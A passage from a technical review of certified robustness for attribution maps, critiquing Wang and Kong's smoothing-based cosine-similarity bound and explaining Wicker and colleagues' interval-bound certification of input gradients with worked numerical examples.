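h(x) = E[g(x + η)], with η uniform in the ball.

When the image moves by ε, the ball moves with it. The overlap of the old and new balls contributes equally to both averages, so any change comes from the parts that they do not share. Let V_U be the volume of those parts and V_S the volume of one ball. If no attribution in the region is longer than M, the averaged map changes by at most

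a = M V_U/V_S.

This step is sound and requires no assumption about linearity or smoothness. From it, Wang and Kong conclude that

cosine similarity ≥ ‖h(x)‖₂ / √(‖h(x)‖₂² + a²).

That formula is correct for a change at right angles to the original map, but such a change does not produce the widest angle. Suppose h(x) = (1, 0) and a = 0.5. The formula promises a cosine similarity of at least 0.894. The vector (0.75, 0.433) is only 0.5 away from (1, 0), and its cosine similarity is 0.866. The argument supports only the bound from the curvature calculation,

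√(1 − (a/‖h(x)‖₂)²),

and only if a is smaller than ‖h(x)‖₂.

The difference matters most when the two balls barely overlap. If they don't overlap at all, a equals 2M, and nothing in this argument prevents the two averages from pointing in opposite directions. The published formula still guarantees a cosine similarity of up to 0.447.

In high dimensions, two balls can overlap very little even when their centres are close. With r = 3.5 and ε = 0.5, they share about 4.5% of their volume on MNIST, so V_U/V_S is about 1.91, and practically none on ImageNet. Since an average of vectors of length at most M cannot be longer than M, the corrected bound can give a guarantee only if the balls share more than half their volume. With r = 3.5, that limits ε to about 0.17 on MNIST and 0.012 on ImageNet.

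The reported lower bounds, all computed with ε = 0.5 or more, range from 0.30 to 0.64 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.30 on ImageNet. The corrected argument gives no guarantee in any of these cases. The published formula also gives at most 0.46 at r = 3.5 and ε = 0.5, but the paper reports 0.51, 0.59 and 0.64 for three MNIST models, so the M used in the experiments was probably not a true upper limit. Completeness, which the paper uses to argue that IG is "well-bounded", limits only the sum of the scores, not the length of the map.

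Wang and Kong tested their bound on 200,000 attacked images for each combination of r and ε, and none fell below it. This test could not reveal the gap in the proof, because it shows only that the perturbations the attacks found did little damage. That damage is again the left-hand side of the inequality.

The method avoids second derivatives, so it scales better than the 2023 bound. Wang and Kong averaged 100,000 noisy copies to compute a bound, which they report took about 15 seconds per ImageNet image. For comparison, they tried an existing certificate, center smoothing, on MNIST. Even at a perturbation of 0.1, it guaranteed only that the cosine similarity stays above −0.21.

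Averaging also does not reliably strengthen a trained defence in practice. On CIFAR-10, under an ℓ2 version of IFIA, it raised the top-k intersection of IG maps from 47.4% to 53.0% for a naturally trained model, but lowered it from 70.8% to 67.3% for IG-NORM and hardly changed it for the model trained with IGR.

### Certified training of the original gradient

Wicker and colleagues certify the input gradient itself, without averaging, and build the certificate into training. Their method, interval bound propagation, tracks ranges of values instead of single values:

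1. Give each pixel a range, from its original value minus ε to its original value plus ε.
2. Pass these ranges forward through the network to obtain a range for the input of every unit.
3. From those, find the range of each unit's derivative. If the input of a ReLU unit can be negative or positive, its derivative can be anything from 0 to 1.
4. Pass the ranges of the derivatives backward to obtain a lower and an upper limit for every entry of the input gradient.

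The backward pass multiplies one range by another. If one factor lies within 2 ± 0.5 and the other within 3 ± 1, the rule that Wicker and colleagues use gives 6 ± (2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1), which is the range from 2 to 10. The true range is 3 to 10. The rule gives a slightly wider range than necessary, but it never leaves out a possible value.

The limits form a box that contains every gradient an attacker can reach. Suppose the original gradient is (1, 0), and the box allows 0.8 to 1.1 for the first score and −0.2 to 0.3 for the second. The corner furthest from the original is (0.8, 0.3), so no attack can cause a mean squared error above 0.065. That corner is also the closest point in the box to a target map of (0, 1), so no attack can bring the error relative to that target below 0.565. No attack can change the ranking either, because the lowest possible first score is higher than the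 highest possible second score.

This certificate does not need a finite L, because the box includes both sides of a jump. The basic method assumes that every layer is fully connected or convolutional and that the activation functions never decrease. It takes about as much computation as four forward passes, far less than averaging thousands of noisy copies. A variant also lets the weights vary within a range, which covers an attacker who alters the model slightly to distort its explanations.

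However, the box can be much too large. Take f(x) = 3 ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x), with x between −0.1 and 0.1. This function is just ReLU(x), so its gradient is 0 or 1. The method treats the two ReLU derivatives as independent, each between 0 and 1, and obtains a range from −2 to 3. Every layer can loosen the bounds in this way. Wicker and colleagues therefore describe the bounds as sound but not complete: a certificate is always valid, but the method can fail to produce one even when no attack exists.

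Training can reduce the slack, because the limits are differentiable. Wicker and colleagues add the size of the box to the training loss, so the network learns weights for which the method can prove more. They report that this gave more robust explanations than earlier heuristic defences on six datasets, from financial tables to colour medical images. No other method in their comparison produced networks with certified explanations on all six.

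The main certificate uses the mean squared error, so it has the same loophole as the norm penalties. Shrinking all the gradients makes a fixed error threshold easier to meet without changing their directions. A threshold relative to the gradient's length, or a bound on the angle, would prevent this.

A small two-class example also shows that the training objective rewards linearity. As Wicker and colleagues enlarged the region they certified during training, the curved decision boundary became straighter, and at the largest setting the network became a linear classifier. The logits of such a model have the same gradient for every input, so the explanation is perfectly stable but no longer distinguishes one input from another.
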